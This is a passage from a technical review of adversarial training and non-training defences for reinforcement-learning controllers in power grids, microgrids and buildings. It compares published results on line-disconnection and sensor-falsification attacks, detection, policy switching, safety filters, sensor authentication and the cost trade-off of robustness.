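In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, Pan and colleagues attacked three agents from the 2020 L2RPN contests. The KAIST agent had won the contest at the World Congress on Computational Intelligence (WCCI), where NANYANG came third, and PARL had won a later contest at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The main test grid has 36 substations and 59 lines, and a run lasts at most 864 five-minute steps, or three days.

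The learned attacker was a PPO network that could disconnect about a sixth of the lines. Pan and colleagues excluded lines whose loss blacked out the grid immediately.

Without an attack, the KAIST agent kept the grid running for 738 steps on average. This fell to 55 steps when an attacker disconnected lines at random, and to 35 against the learned attacker. The PARL agent kept the grid running for all 864 steps without an attack but for only 7 against the learned attacker. In most runs, disconnecting one line was enough to cause a blackout.

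Pan and colleagues then trained the KAIST agent to withstand attacks. They trained it for 100 epochs (rounds of training) without an attacker, then for another 100 against an attacker that had stopped learning. They did this with three kinds of attacker. Training was difficult when the second stage started with an untrained agent. In the table, an agent that did nothing would score 0 when there was no attack, and the maximum score is 100.

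| Attacker in training | Test: no attack | Test: random lines | Test: mostly busy lines | Test: learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2 | −72.1 | −72.9 | −76.5 |
| Random lines | 42.2 | −60.2 | −51.4 | −85.7 |
| Mostly busy lines | 44.9 | −69.3 | −54.9 | −82.8 |
| Learned attacker | 56.3 | −24.1 | −16.3 | −39.0 |

Training against the learned attacker raised the agent's score by 15.1 points when there was no attack. The agent trained this way completed all ten test runs without a blackout, while every other version had at least one. Under the learned attack, it lasted 333 steps, a little over a day, compared with 46 steps for the unhardened agent.

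Both agents trained against random attackers scored slightly worse under the learned attack than the agent with no hardening, although they did better against random attacks. Hardening a controller with simulated storms may therefore not protect it from an attacker who picks the most damaging line.

Even the best agent lost 95 points under the learned attack, and its score of −39.0 may be too favourable because Pan and colleagues tested it with the attacker they had already trained. A new attacker trained against the hardened agent might find other weak points. They left alternating training of the agent and the attacker for future work, citing evidence that it converges slowly and does not produce more robust agents.

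Their comparison between agents shows that a high score without an attack is a poor guide to robustness. Without an attack, the KAIST agent scored 47.9 and the NANYANG agent 2.7. An attacker trained against a third, weaker agent lowered the KAIST agent's score to −23.1 and the NANYANG agent's only to −6.8. This is the fairest of their comparisons because the attacker was trained on neither agent. An attacker trained on the NANYANG agent reduced both scores to about −50.

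Pan and colleagues suggest that the NANYANG agent may be more robust because it combines two agents and uses whichever one predicts the higher reward. Nobody had hardened either agent, so the 45-point difference between their clean scores does not measure the cost of robustness.

### What the competitions add

Grid operators follow the *N-1* rule, under which the grid must keep working after the loss of any single line or power plant. In *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*, Omnes, Marot and Donnot (2020) describe an opponent they built at RTE to bring this rule into the NeurIPS contest. Once a day, at a random time, the opponent disconnects one of ten lines for four hours. It is more likely to attack lines carrying more current than usual, but it spreads its attacks so that contestants cannot predict them.

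Leading agents from both contests were run with and without the opponent. An agent scored 0 for doing nothing and 80 for completing a run, with up to 20 more points for low operating costs.

| Agent | Contest it entered | Without opponent | With opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| rl_agnet | With opponent | 71.2 | 61.1 |
| lujixiang | With opponent | 73.7 | 45.0 |
| binbinchen | With opponent | 64.0 | 52.4 |
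| zenghsh3 | Without opponent | 58.2 | 19.1 |
| reco_powerline, a simple baseline | – | 25.8 | 10.8 |

The three agents from the contest with an opponent beat zenghsh3 in both tests. Omnes and colleagues caution that zenghsh3 was the only strong agent they had from the other contest. The agents also came from different teams and had different designs, so preparation for the opponent is only one possible reason for the gap.

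In these figures, the comparison between lujixiang and rl_agnet comes closest to showing how much performance is lost without the opponent in return for robustness. Lujixiang had the highest score without the opponent because it kept energy losses low, even though it failed one run. Rl_agnet scored 2.5 points lower than lujixiang without the opponent and 16 points higher with it.

Omnes and colleagues tested whether the agents prepared for outages. At every step, they simulated the loss of each of the ten lines and checked whether any other line became overloaded. Their score gives 95% of the weight to the worst fifth of these simulated losses. Rl_agnet did best in almost all of the 24 test weeks. Binbinchen and lujixiang did about as well as the simple baseline, probably because they rely on reacting after a line fails.

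Reacting to an outage adds no cost until one happens. Keeping spare capacity on the lines may add a little cost every day, because the cheapest way to route power often loads some lines heavily. Rl_agnet was better prepared for outages than the others and still had the second-highest clean score, so preparation seems to have added little daily cost on this grid.

The opponent was also much milder than a learned attacker. The tests by Pan and colleagues included a "mostly busy lines" attacker based on this opponent, and training the KAIST agent against it did not protect the agent from the learned attacker. The PARL agent had won the NeurIPS contest, where it had probably met such outages, but it still lasted only 7 steps against the learned attacker.

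### When an attacker falsifies voltage readings

In *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, Chung and Zhang trained a controller for the 123-point local network introduced earlier. They used a variant of DQN that is less prone to overestimating the return from each action. The attacker can change only the voltage readings, each by at most 0.1.

The two attacks were a single-step gradient method and an iterative one with 20 smaller steps. The hardened controllers trained without attacks for the first 1,000 episodes to establish a stable policy, after which attacks occurred with a probability of one half. The score is the negative of a combined penalty for voltage deviations, equipment switching and power losses, so a score closer to zero is better.

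| Controller | No attack | Single-step attack | Iterative attack | Voltage violations, iterative attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −7.11 | −23.34 | −19.96 | 5,437 |
| Trained on single-step attacks | −6.88 | −9.43 | −10.35 | 257 |
| Trained on iterative attacks | −6.73 | −9.16 | −8.49 | 0 |

Without an attack, the hardened controllers scored 3% and 5% better than the standard one. The controller trained on iterative attacks had no voltage violations under either attack. The tests covered 50 runs of 24 hourly steps each.

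Which attack is stronger depends on the measure. The single-step attack lowered the standard controller's score more, but the iterative attack caused more violations (5,437 compared with 3,000). The iterative attack also made smaller changes, pushing 44% of the altered readings to the limit, compared with 92% for the single-step attack.

The limit of 0.1 is large for this problem. Chung and Zhang express voltages as a fraction of their normal value and allow them to range from 0.95 to 1.05. If the limit applies on that scale, an attacker can make a voltage at the top of the permitted band look like one at the bottom, so the readings would be a poor guide to which way to correct. If the standard controller used these readings well, protection should then substantially reduce performance when there is no attack. The small improvement without an attack suggests that the standard controller did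 not use them well.

Neither attack plans ahead. A learned attacker did far more damage than a gradient attack in the Grid2Op test by Tjhay and colleagues described earlier, so the zero violations are evidence of protection only against gradient attacks.

### Why did hardening improve normal operation?

A negative clean cost means that the standard controller was not optimal or that the test conditions differed from those in training. This can happen in several ways, and the two studies rule out different ones.

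| Possible reason | Pan and colleagues, switching | Chung and Zhang, voltage |
|---|---|---|
| The hardened controller trained for longer | Mostly ruled out by the agents trained on random attacks | Ruled out, with 9,000 episodes as the listed length for all controllers |
| The clean test already includes line outages | Not ruled out | Ruled out, since only the loads vary |
| Standard training stopped short of the optimum | Not ruled out | Not ruled out, and likely |
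| Attacks provide harder practice | Supported | Supported, but weakly |
| Chance differences between training runs | Unlikely | Not ruled out |

The KAIST agents trained on random attacks had the same 100 extra epochs as the agent trained on learned attacks, but their clean scores rose by only 1.0 and 3.7 points, while its clean score rose by 15.1. Extra training alone therefore explains little of the 15.1-point gain, though an agent trained for 100 more epochs without any attacker would have been a stricter control.

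Even without an attacker, the L2RPN simulator takes lines out of service for maintenance and in response to environmental hazards. Training against an attacker that cuts lines therefore also gives an agent practice for the test without an attacker. The result may not carry over to an attacker that falsifies readings, or to a grid where outages are rare.

The standard voltage controller caused 650 voltage violations in 1,200 steps with accurate readings, so it was clearly far from optimal. Chung and Zhang were surprised that it learned more slowly than the hardened controllers and finished training with the lowest reward, even though it never faced an attack. All the controllers trained for the same time, but the standard one may still have been undertrained, and a longer run might have closed the gap.

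In both studies, the clean score rose with the strength of the attacks used in training. The KAIST agent's score rose from 41.2 with no attacker to 42.2, 44.9 and 56.3, and the voltage controller's rose from −7.11 to −6.88 and −6.73. Ordinary scenarios may seldom bring a grid close to overload, so an agent trained only on them would get little practice at recovering. Chung and Zhang trained the voltage controller on only ten load profiles, varied by up to 20% either way, so false readings may have added variety. They suggest that the attacks improved the controller's exploration.

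Pan and colleagues trained three agents of each kind. The standard error was 3.4 points for the unhardened agents and 0.1 for the agents trained against the learned attacker, both small next to the 15-point gain. Chung and Zhang do not report how much their results varied between training runs, and a difference of 0.38 between two controllers could easily come from their random seeds.

The effects of harder practice and undertraining are hard to tell apart, because practice helps most when a controller still has a lot to learn. One test would be to train the standard controller on equally difficult conditions without an attacker, for example by taking lines out of service at the evening peak. In the building experiments, ActivePLR improved normal operation by training on difficult weather without an attacker. If similar training also improved a grid controller, that controller would be the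 right baseline, and hardening could turn out to worsen normal operation by comparison.

A combined score can also hide higher operating costs. When the KAIST agent avoids a blackout, it keeps collecting rewards for the rest of the run, so its score would rise even if it ran the grid slightly less economically than before. Pan and colleagues interpret the higher score as evidence of lower energy costs, but the total does not separate changes in cost from the rewards gained by avoiding blackouts. Comparing costs only in runs that both agents complete would separate them.

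### A controller that lost more power to keep the voltage safe

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Volt-VAR Optimization in Active Distribution System* (Chen, Cai and Meliopoulos, 2024) reports power losses and voltage violations separately. The controller has to keep the voltage within 5% of its normal value while losing as little power as possible in the lines. The uncertainty comes from errors in forecasts of solar output and demand.

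The paper builds on deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a training algorithm for continuous actions. The robust version receives each forecast and a range for it. A statistical method called conformal prediction sets the range from past errors, so that it should contain the true value 95% of the time. The paper treats forecast errors as attacks on the readings, but the training never searches for the most damaging error.

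Chen, Cai and Meliopoulos tested both versions on three standard networks, using solar data and half-hourly demand from London smart meters. They also tested a conventional optimiser, which solves a mathematical model of the network at every step.

| Network | Losses, standard DDPG | Losses, robust DDPG | Change | Losses, optimiser | Violations, standard DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 points | 38.0 kW | 41.1 kW | +8% | 36.0 kW | 2.3% |
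| 123 points | 128 kW | 133 kW | +4% | 146 kW | 7.6% |
| 8,500 points | 350 kW | 392 kW | +12% | 451 kW | 6.3% |

The robust controller and the optimiser had no violations on any network. At the researchers' price of $20 per MWh for lost energy, the robust controller's extra losses would cost about $540 a year on the smallest network and $7,400 on the largest, which has 1,177 loads.

Every test used imperfect forecasts, so these figures do not strictly measure the performance lost under clean conditions. The extra losses and the protection both occur in ordinary operation. Because the benefit does not depend on an attack, the case for this kind of robustness is easier to judge than the case for resisting attacks. The study did not include an attacker, so it does not show whether the robust controller would also withstand deliberately false readings.

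The size of the increase depends on the controller used for comparison. On the largest network, a DQN controller lost only 227 kW, and the robust controller's losses were 73% higher than that. But the DQN controller broke the voltage limits in 8.4% of cases, so it reduced losses partly by allowing these violations.

The robust controller lost 14% more power than the optimiser on the smallest network, but 9% less on the 123-point network and 13% less on the largest. The optimiser took 52 seconds per decision on the 123-point network and more than half an hour on the largest, while the learned controllers took well under a tenth of a second. On a small network, the optimiser would be the better choice if it had an accurate model.

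The separate figures suggest another reading of Chung and Zhang's result. Their score adds power losses to voltage penalties, so a hardened controller could waste more power and still score better by holding the voltage closer to normal. They do not give separate figures for the test without attacks, so readers cannot tell whether this happened.

### Microgrids and the controller that does nothing

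*Adversarially Robust Reinforcement Learning for Energy Management in Microgrids with Voltage Regulation* (Domínguez, Zhou and Liang, 2026) simulates a microgrid on the 123-point network, with solar panels and batteries in homes. The controller receives only four numbers, the total active and reactive power of the solar panels and of the loads. (Reactive power flows back and forth without delivering energy, and operators use it to hold the voltage steady.) In the main tests, each number has a random error of up to 0.05.

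To make a PPO controller more robust, the researchers penalized policies whose costs depend strongly on misread conditions. They also compared a controller that sets the batteries' active power directly with one that makes small changes to active and reactive power. In the second case, software limits the changes to what the equipment can carry out.

| Controller | Share of connection points outside the voltage limits |
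|---|---|
| Direct settings, standard | 93.9% |
| Direct settings, hardened | 93.9% |
| Small changes, standard | 0% |
| Small changes, hardened | 8.3% |
| Doing nothing | 0% |

The kind of action accounted for almost all of the difference, and hardening did not fix the controllers that set the power directly. Among controllers that made small changes to the power instead, the hardened one did slightly worse than the standard one in this test. In a separate comparison, both kept the voltage within limits and had almost the same average voltage, 0.996 of normal, so the evidence that hardening worsens performance is weak.

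There is little evidence of a benefit either. Domínguez and colleagues also tested the controllers against an attack that uses estimates of future return. The average penalty was 0.94 for the hardened controller and 0.98 for the standard one, a gap smaller than the spread of either. A controller trained on random errors did much worse, at 3.01. Training on random disturbances also failed to prepare the KAIST agent for targeted ones.

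This network stayed within its voltage limits without any control, so a learned controller could only add voltage problems. Any benefit would have to come from lower energy costs, which the voltage results do not include.

*A Coordinated Day-Ahead and Real-Time Networked Multi-Microgrid Scheduling Framework* (2026) applies *state-adversarial* training, which prepares a controller for false readings, to groups of connected microgrids. It combines this training with day-ahead planning and a new forecasting network, and reports lower operating costs and better robustness. Better forecasts and planning would also reduce costs, so the adversarial training may still have raised them.

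Researchers have also applied adversarial training to frequency control, where generators adjust their output to balance supply and demand. Simple feedback controllers usually do this, so a fair test of an adversarially trained controller would compare it with them.

### How a conventional controller copes with the same attack

*Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (Chen, Arnold and colleagues, 2021) compared learned controllers with model predictive control, a likely fallback, on voltage regulation in a 6-point and a 39-point grid. The attacker could change the rescaled readings by at most 0.05. It did not know the controller's parameters but could observe how the controller's actions responded to different readings. One learned controller used PPO and the other used advantage actor-critic (A2C), a related algorithm. Each cell gives the average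 score without an attack, then under attack.

| Controller | 6-point grid | 39-point grid |
|---|---|---|
| Model predictive control | −0.67 / −0.73 | −1.41 / −2.44 |
| PPO | −0.13 / −5.91 | −2.91 / −15.44 |
| A2C | −0.31 / −3.06 | −1.42 / −8.21 |

On the small grid, the learned controllers did better than model predictive control without an attack but far worse under attack. Their advantage without an attack is uncertain because the differences in score are smaller than the spread across the 200 test samples. On the larger grid, model predictive control matched A2C without an attack and lost about 1 point under attack, while A2C lost almost 7.

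Chen, Arnold and colleagues did not harden the learned controllers, so it is unknown how much hardening would lower their performance on these grids when there is no attack. This hardly matters for the 39-point grid, because hardening A2C would have to recover most of its 7-point loss just to match model predictive control, and any drop in performance without attacks would put it behind on ordinary days. However, the comparison assumes that the operator has a usable model of the grid. The model predictive controller had a simplified version of the simulator's equations, which is more than many operators of local networks have.

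## What can be done outside training to keep both?

An operator can also leave the efficient policy unchanged and add protections around it, such as checking the readings for tampering, switching to a safer controller when they look false, limiting what any command can do, or securing the readings themselves. These measures usually reduce performance in normal operation much less than hardening does. Each is vulnerable to some attackers, though, and researchers have tested few of them on energy systems under attack.

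### Can a statistical check find false readings?

Broda-Milian and colleagues tried to detect their own attacks on the CityLearn house with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test, which measures how much two sets of data differ and whether chance could explain the difference. Weather and demand change with the season and the hour, so the test often detected a difference between genuine readings from different months or weeks, or from odd and even hours. They solved this by splitting each day at random into two groups of 12 hours. A hundred such splits showed how much two sets of genuine readings normally differ.

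The test detected an attack that could change readings by 0.05 of their range, but missed one limited to 0.03. In Broda-Milian's units, 0.03 equals 0.8 °C of outdoor temperature, 3 percentage points of battery charge or one cent per kWh. The outdoor temperature normally changes by about 0.7 °C from one hour to the next, so an error of that size is easy to overlook. The smaller attack still raised the electricity use of a SAC controller by nearly 10%.

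The attack was detectable from the changes between successive readings because it chose each hour's errors separately. A reading might be too high at three o'clock and too low at four. The average hourly change rose by 49% for temperature and 20% for price. The MMD test on these changes gave a probability of zero that they came from the same source as the genuine ones.

That result required a year of readings. Under attack, 97.6% of the individual hourly changes were within the normal range, so an operator could rarely have raised an alarm over a single hour. The researchers also had the true readings for comparison. A real operator has only past data, and a new electric car can make this year's readings look suspicious even without an attack. An attacker who interferes only during a few evening peaks would leave very few altered readings to test.

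A detector limits the damage even when an attacker can evade it, because evading it requires smaller changes. The SAC controller's electricity score was 1.24 under the 0.05 attack and roughly 0.97 under the attack that passed the test on the readings. Against the controller with a list of 20 actions, the only attack that passed raised consumption by 3%.

How well an attack can be detected depends on what the attacker knows. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes an attacker who replays old recordings, which is easier to detect, from one who knows the system completely and can produce false data that statistically matches the real data. It also considers an attacker who starts with no knowledge and learns the system by watching it. Detection is especially hard for a controller trained without a model of its equipment,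 because it has no predictions to compare with the readings.

### How false alarms become a clean cost

A detector that switches to another controller costs something whenever it switches without an attack. If the system spends a share $q$ of normal time under the substitute controller, then

$$\text{clean cost} = q\,\big(J_{\text{efficient}} - J_{\text{substitute}}\big)$$

The first two rows of the table below show the standard and hardened controllers for the household from the first section. Suppose that a detector recognises 95% of attack days and wrongly flags 6% of ordinary days, and that a simple timer saves 5% whether or not anyone attacks.

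| Arrangement | Savings on ordinary days | Savings on attack days |
|---|---|---|
| Standard controller only | 20% | −10% |
| Hardened controller only | 16% | 8% |
| Standard, switching to hardened | 19.8% | 7.1% |
| Standard, switching to the timer | 19.1% | 4.3% |

Switching to the hardened controller keeps most of its protection and reduces the loss in clean performance from 4 points to about 0.2. A designer who has already trained both controllers therefore has good reason to install both.

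The advantage depends on how long the substitute runs after each alarm. If the detector checks every hour with a 1% false-alarm rate, and the substitute runs for 24 hours after the latest alarm, the substitute controls the system for 21% of normal time ($1 - 0.99^{24}$). With the timer as the substitute, the clean cost rises to 3.2 points, nearly as much as permanent hardening.

If alarms go to a person, that person may also ignore them, as Broda-Milian warns of detectors with many false positives. A 6% rate produces about 22 false alarms a year, so if a real attack happens on one day a year, only about one alarm in 24 is genuine. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, list alarm errors among the risks of AI in industrial control, because they distract operators and can cause unnecessary shutdowns.

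### A grid controller that switches when it is uncertain

The detection rates in the household example are close to those in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026), which were measured on a simulated local grid with 907 connection points. At a threshold where the detector caught 95% of unusual episodes, the false-alarm rate was between 5.8% and 7.8%, depending on how many neural networks the detector used.

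Each of these networks predicts the range of returns the chosen action might bring. Their predictions tend to be similar in situations like those in training and to differ in unfamiliar ones. If they differ by more than a set threshold, an optimiser takes over and computes the cheapest action that satisfies the grid's limits at that moment.

Zhang set the threshold using cases in which the learned controller did much worse than a reference controller. With a threshold that missed 10% of these cases, the optimiser ran in 75.8% of the held-out test episodes and removed 94.0% of the excess cost from broken grid limits. With a threshold that missed 20%, it ran in 61.5% of episodes and removed 88.0%. The tests covered unusual conditions such as demand surges and sudden losses of solar power, so these shares do not measure how often the optimiser would run on ordinary days.

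Simpler detectors, which only measure how far a situation lies from the training data, recognised unusual episodes about as well as the networks' disagreement did. But their scores correlated slightly negatively with the reward the controller lost (around −0.2), while the networks' disagreement correlated with it at 0.61. Unusual days are often harmless, and a detector that responds to likely harm can leave the efficient policy running on those days.

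False sensor data also raised disagreement among the networks in a second, smaller test grid. However, the simulated attacker tried only to make the controller perform badly, not to keep the networks in agreement. An attacker with access to the networks could try to do both.

The optimiser receives the same readings as the learned controller, so a sensor attack may distort its decisions too. Switching to it could still help, because conventional controllers can be less sensitive to small errors, as model predictive control was on the 39-point grid.

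### Choosing among several policies

If detection is unreliable, an operator can choose between controllers based on their results. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-case Attacks*, train a small set of policies and choose among them during operation. The set can leave out any *dominated* policy, meaning one that some random mixture of the others matches against every attacker.

For the two-price battery, the set needs only two policies, following the price and idling. Idling does better than always charging both with and without an attack. Charging on half of the low readings gives the same results as tossing a coin between following the price and idling.

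At the start of each run, the software picks a policy at random according to a set of weights. After run $t$, it updates the weight $\omega$ of every policy $\pi$:

$$\omega_{t+1}(\pi) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(\eta \sum_{s=1}^{t} \hat R_s(\pi)\Big), \qquad \hat R_s(\pi) = \begin{cases} R_s/\omega_s(\pi) & \text{if } \pi \text{ was used in run } s \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$R_s$ is the total reward of run $s$, and $\eta$ sets how quickly the weights respond. Dividing by the weight compensates for how seldom the software tries some policies. The controller does not have to detect an attack, because the weight of the policy that follows the price falls if that policy no longer earns good rewards.

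The guarantee compares this procedure with the best single policy in the set, chosen with hindsight. With $K$ policies, $T$ runs of $H$ steps and rewards between 0 and 1, the average shortfall per run is at most

$$2H\sqrt{\frac{K\ln K}{T}}$$

The attacker may change tactics at every run. If the set has no good policy for some attack, the shortfall relative to the best possible policy can grow by as much as the best policy in the set falls short of it on that attack.

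This learning is slow for a building. With three policies and one run per day, the limit falls to 10% of the highest possible return only after about 1,300 days, or three and a half years. The limit is pessimistic, but Liu and colleagues still needed up to 800 runs to find the best policy in their robot experiments. During that time, the hardened policies also run on some ordinary days, which adds to the loss in clean performance.

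The method performed well on simulated robots. The table compares it with WocaR, the hardening method described earlier that estimates the return from each action under continued attack. Each cell gives the clean return, then the lowest return across four types of attack.

| Robot | WocaR | Set of five policies |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,616 / 2,390 | 3,652 / 2,526 |
| Walker2d | 4,156 / 2,722 | 6,319 / 5,803 |
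| HalfCheetah | 6,032 / 4,269 | 7,095 / 4,411 |
| Ant | 5,596 / 3,164 | 5,769 / 4,312 |

The set of policies did better than the rival methods on every robot, with and without attacks, and three policies were enough to beat them under the strongest attack. Training took about twice as long as with WocaR. The comparison included only hardened controllers, so it doesn't measure how much clean return the set loses compared with a standard controller.

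Liu and colleagues also prove that no efficient procedure can always perform nearly as well as the best of all possible policies, although their counterexample requires an attacker who can make very different states look alike. They prove that in some problems with $H$ steps, a near-optimal set has to contain at least $2^H$ policies, which is almost 17 million for 24 hourly steps.

An attacker who knows about the defence can look for interference that hurts even the best policy in the set. With the two-price battery, following the price earns 2 euros per hour when the readings are accurate and loses 3 when they are flipped. If the attacker flips the readings on 40% of days, following the price averages $0.6 \times 2 - 0.4 \times 3 = 0$, no better than idling. The defence also can't stop a single well-timed attack, because the weights change only after a run has ended.

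*Meta Policy Switching for Secure UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Airspace* (2025) applies the idea to drones. Its method trains policies against attacks of different strengths, then learns which one suits the current attack. The guarantee holds only if the attack's strength changes slowly or stays constant for long periods. The evidence for choosing among policies this way comes from simulated robots and drones, not energy systems. The closest energy example is the NANYANG grid agent, which chooses between two component agents.

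### Limiting what a deceived controller can do

Limits on a controller's actions can reduce the damage from an attack even if nobody notices it. An attacker who switches the battery between charging and discharging every hour, as the most damaging CityLearn attack nearly did, could fill it up to 12 times a day. A rule that allows one full charge a day would cap the damage, and would have little effect on normal operation in a house that mainly stores midday solar power for the evening.

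Suppose a 10 kWh battery normally earns €3 a day by charging at 10 cents per kWh and replacing power that costs 40 cents. With the rule in place, an attacker who reversed its schedule could make it lose at most €3 a day. The rule only has to count the battery's own charging, so a false price or temperature cannot weaken it. An attacker would have to change the rule or send commands that bypass it, which is harder if the rule runs inside the battery's electronics.

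Limits of this kind have run in real buildings. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, let a learned controller run the cooling plants of a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building. Every five minutes, it read 50 measurements and chose 12 settings, in these steps:

1. The software draws 100,000 candidate actions that respect fixed limits on each setting.
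2. A group of neural networks predicts the energy use of each candidate and its effect on 24 quantities that must stay within bounds.
3. The software discards a candidate if the predicted value plus a safety margin exceeds a bound. The margin grows with the disagreement between the networks.
4. It usually picks the remaining candidate with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for uncertainty, and sometimes tries another to gather data.
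5. The building's own management system checks the action and can change it.

The management system could also switch back to the usual rule-based controller, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes as the fallback when no candidate is safe.

The learned controller used about 9% less energy than the rule-based one at one site and 13% less at the other. These savings are still useful, and they already account for any loss from the limits. The survey cautions that the evidence comes from two field experiments, with no lasting, wide rollout. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) lists other cooling deployments, including telecommunications sites and a 15,000 m² commercial building in northern Europe.

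Nobody attacked these cooling plants, and their protections would not be equally effective against an attack. The fixed limits on settings work whatever the sensors report. The predicted bounds depend on the 50 measurements, so a falsely low water temperature reading could make an unsafe action look safe.

A *safety filter* has the same weakness. It takes the action that the learned policy wants, $u_c$, and the estimated state $\hat x$, and applies the nearest action that keeps the system safe:

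$$u = \arg\min_{u'} \|u' - u_c\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(\hat x, u') \in \mathcal{S}$$

Here $f$ predicts the next state and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of safe states. When the desired action is already safe, the filter doesn't change it, so performance doesn't suffer. But if the estimated state is wrong, the filter checks the action against the wrong state. *Data-Driven and Stealthy Deactivation of Safety Filters* (2024) shows that falsified measurements can effectively switch such a filter off.

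A designer can make the filter allow for false readings, but part of the clean cost returns. In the office where the thermometer may read 2 °C too low, the filter has to start cooling at 24 °C, just as the hardened controller did. The filter still costs less than hardening because it interferes only near the comfort limit, so the policy can otherwise respond fully to prices and forecasts. *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) develops a filter that handles severe sensor attacks and is intended for flight control and robots.

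Simulated grid controllers usually keep each device within its rating by clipping the action, as Zhang's does. Voltages and line loads depend on the whole network, so Zhang's controller learns through penalties to keep them within limits. The form of the action can also help, as small adjustments did in the microgrid study from the previous section. In real high-voltage grids, where learned tools mostly advise staff, the safeguard is usually an operator who decides whether to act, but who may be looking at the same false readings.

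### Protecting the readings

If nobody can falsify a reading, the controller can rely on it fully and loses no performance when there is no attack. Authentication is the most direct way to protect readings. The sensor adds a short code to each message, computed from the reading, the time and a secret key, and the receiver rejects any message whose code does not match. According to Broda-Milian and colleagues, some communication protocols common in solar equipment and North American grids let an intruder on the local network alter data in transit. Authentication would stop that, but it does not help if the intruder controls the sensor itself or warms the thermometer by hand.

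Redundant sensors cover some of those cases. Suppose an office has three thermometers and uses the middle reading. If the two accurate ones show 25.8 and 26.1 °C, an attacker who controls the third can only move the result between those values. The possible error falls from 2 °C to 0.3 °C, and the margin below the comfort limit can shrink too. The middle of $2f+1$ readings stays within the range of the accurate ones even if $f$ are false. An attacker who gets into the device that collects all three readings can falsify them all, so they should travel by separate routes.

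*Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2024) extends this idea to sensors that measure different things. It works out which states remain plausible when some sensors may be compromised, then derives conditions for keeping the system safe in all of them. The sensors must overlap enough that the state can still be determined from the uncompromised ones. The work is theoretical, covers only linear systems, and includes no test on an energy system.

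A building can often cross-check readings without buying more sensors. Of the 31 readings in the CityLearn house, 27 are the time and date, weather, carbon intensity or electricity prices, and in a real house the controller could compare most of these with a clock or a second public source. The other four are the household load, solar output, battery charge and net consumption. They are tied together by

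$$\text{net consumption} = \text{load} - \text{solar output} + \text{battery charging}$$

An attacker who falsifies one term of the equation has to falsify another to keep it balanced. The controller can also predict the battery's charge from its previous charge and the power that has flowed in since. A 10 kWh battery that was half full and took in 2 kWh should read about 69% if 5% of that energy was lost, so a reading of 40% is clearly wrong. The prediction drifts over time, so the controller has to reset it whenever the battery is full or empty.

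In CityLearn, the attacker used in training could shift the battery's charge reading by 32% of its range. If such a check had rejected errors above 5%, the designer could have trained against a much weaker attacker, and the controller could have made more use of the reading.

Power grids have a more developed version called *state estimation*. Operators measure more voltages and power flows than they need, compute the grid state that fits them best, and treat a large mismatch as a sign of bad data. An attacker who knows the grid's layout can change several measurements together so that they still fit, and Zhang notes that such attacks can evade conventional checks. Moving-target defence changes the grid's settings from time to time so that the attacker's knowledge goes out of date. *ROAM* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to adapt these changes. Moving the settings away from their most efficient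 values can increase losses, so this defence may also worsen performance when there is no attack.

### When is this cheaper than retraining?

A designer can train a hardened controller once and copy it to any number of buildings, but every copy gives up some savings each year. Sensors and secure communication cost money at each site, mostly at installation. For a household with a €1,500 annual bill, a clean cost of 4 points is €60 a year. A €50 upgrade that made hardening unnecessary would pay for itself within a year, while €1,000 of replacement equipment would take almost 17 years to do so.

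Protecting the data therefore makes most sense when a few readings, such as a thermometer reading near a strict comfort limit, drive most decisions and the operator can verify them cheaply. On a local grid with hundreds of old meters, hardening the controller may be cheaper, especially if it is already far from optimal and robust training improves it.

Neither authentication nor redundant sensors would help against an attacker who disconnects power lines, because the readings are accurate. Against such an attack, the operator needs spare capacity or a controller trained for outages.

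## How much normal performance is worth giving up?

If attacks are rare, hardening a controller is worthwhile on average only when it prevents a very large loss per attack. A single home battery can hardly cause a loss that large, but a plant that could help black out a region might. For such a plant, an average can also obscure the losses that matter most.

### The break-even rule

Let $C$ be the clean cost per hour and $G$ the amount by which the hardened controller beats the standard one in an hour under attack. If attacks fill a share $p$ of the hours, hardening gains $pG$ per hour on average and gives up $(1-p)C$. It pays when

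$$pG > (1-p)\,C \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{C}{C+G}$$

In the two-price battery, idling gives up 2 euros in each normal hour and avoids a loss of 3 euros in each attacked hour, so it is more profitable on average when attacks fill more than 40% of the hours. Charging on half of the low readings has the same break-even point because the trade-off curve is a straight line. An operator who cares only about average profit therefore does best by either following the price fully or leaving the battery idle.

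The trade-off curve for the hot water tank bends, so the attack frequency that justifies more robustness depends on how robust the controller already is. If the attacker's disturbance is as strong as the ordinary noise, correcting 70% of the deviation instead of 62% is worthwhile when attacks occur in more than about 3% of hours, while going from 90% to 100% is worthwhile only above 73%.

The table applies the rule to the household from the first section and to the simulated robots in the earlier comparison of training methods from *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*. For the robots, the share is of episodes instead of hours.

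| Controller | Clean cost $C$ | Gain under attack $G$ | Hardening pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household battery | 4 points | 18 points | 18% |
| Hopper, adversarial training | 980 | 922 | 52% |
| Walker2d, adversarial training | 2,567 | 934 | 73% |
| HalfCheetah, adversarial training | 3,636 | 1,292 | 74% |
| Ant, adversarial training | 3,672 | 4,755 | 44% |
| HalfCheetah, full BARPO | 211 | 3,394 | 6% |
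| Ant, full BARPO | 357 | 5,932 | 6% |

Better training shifted the break-even point far more than any plausible change in the attack rate could. On Hopper and Walker2d, full BARPO did not reduce performance without attacks, so it is worth using at any attack rate. The same is true of hardening the grid-switching agent that scored higher afterward even without an attacker.

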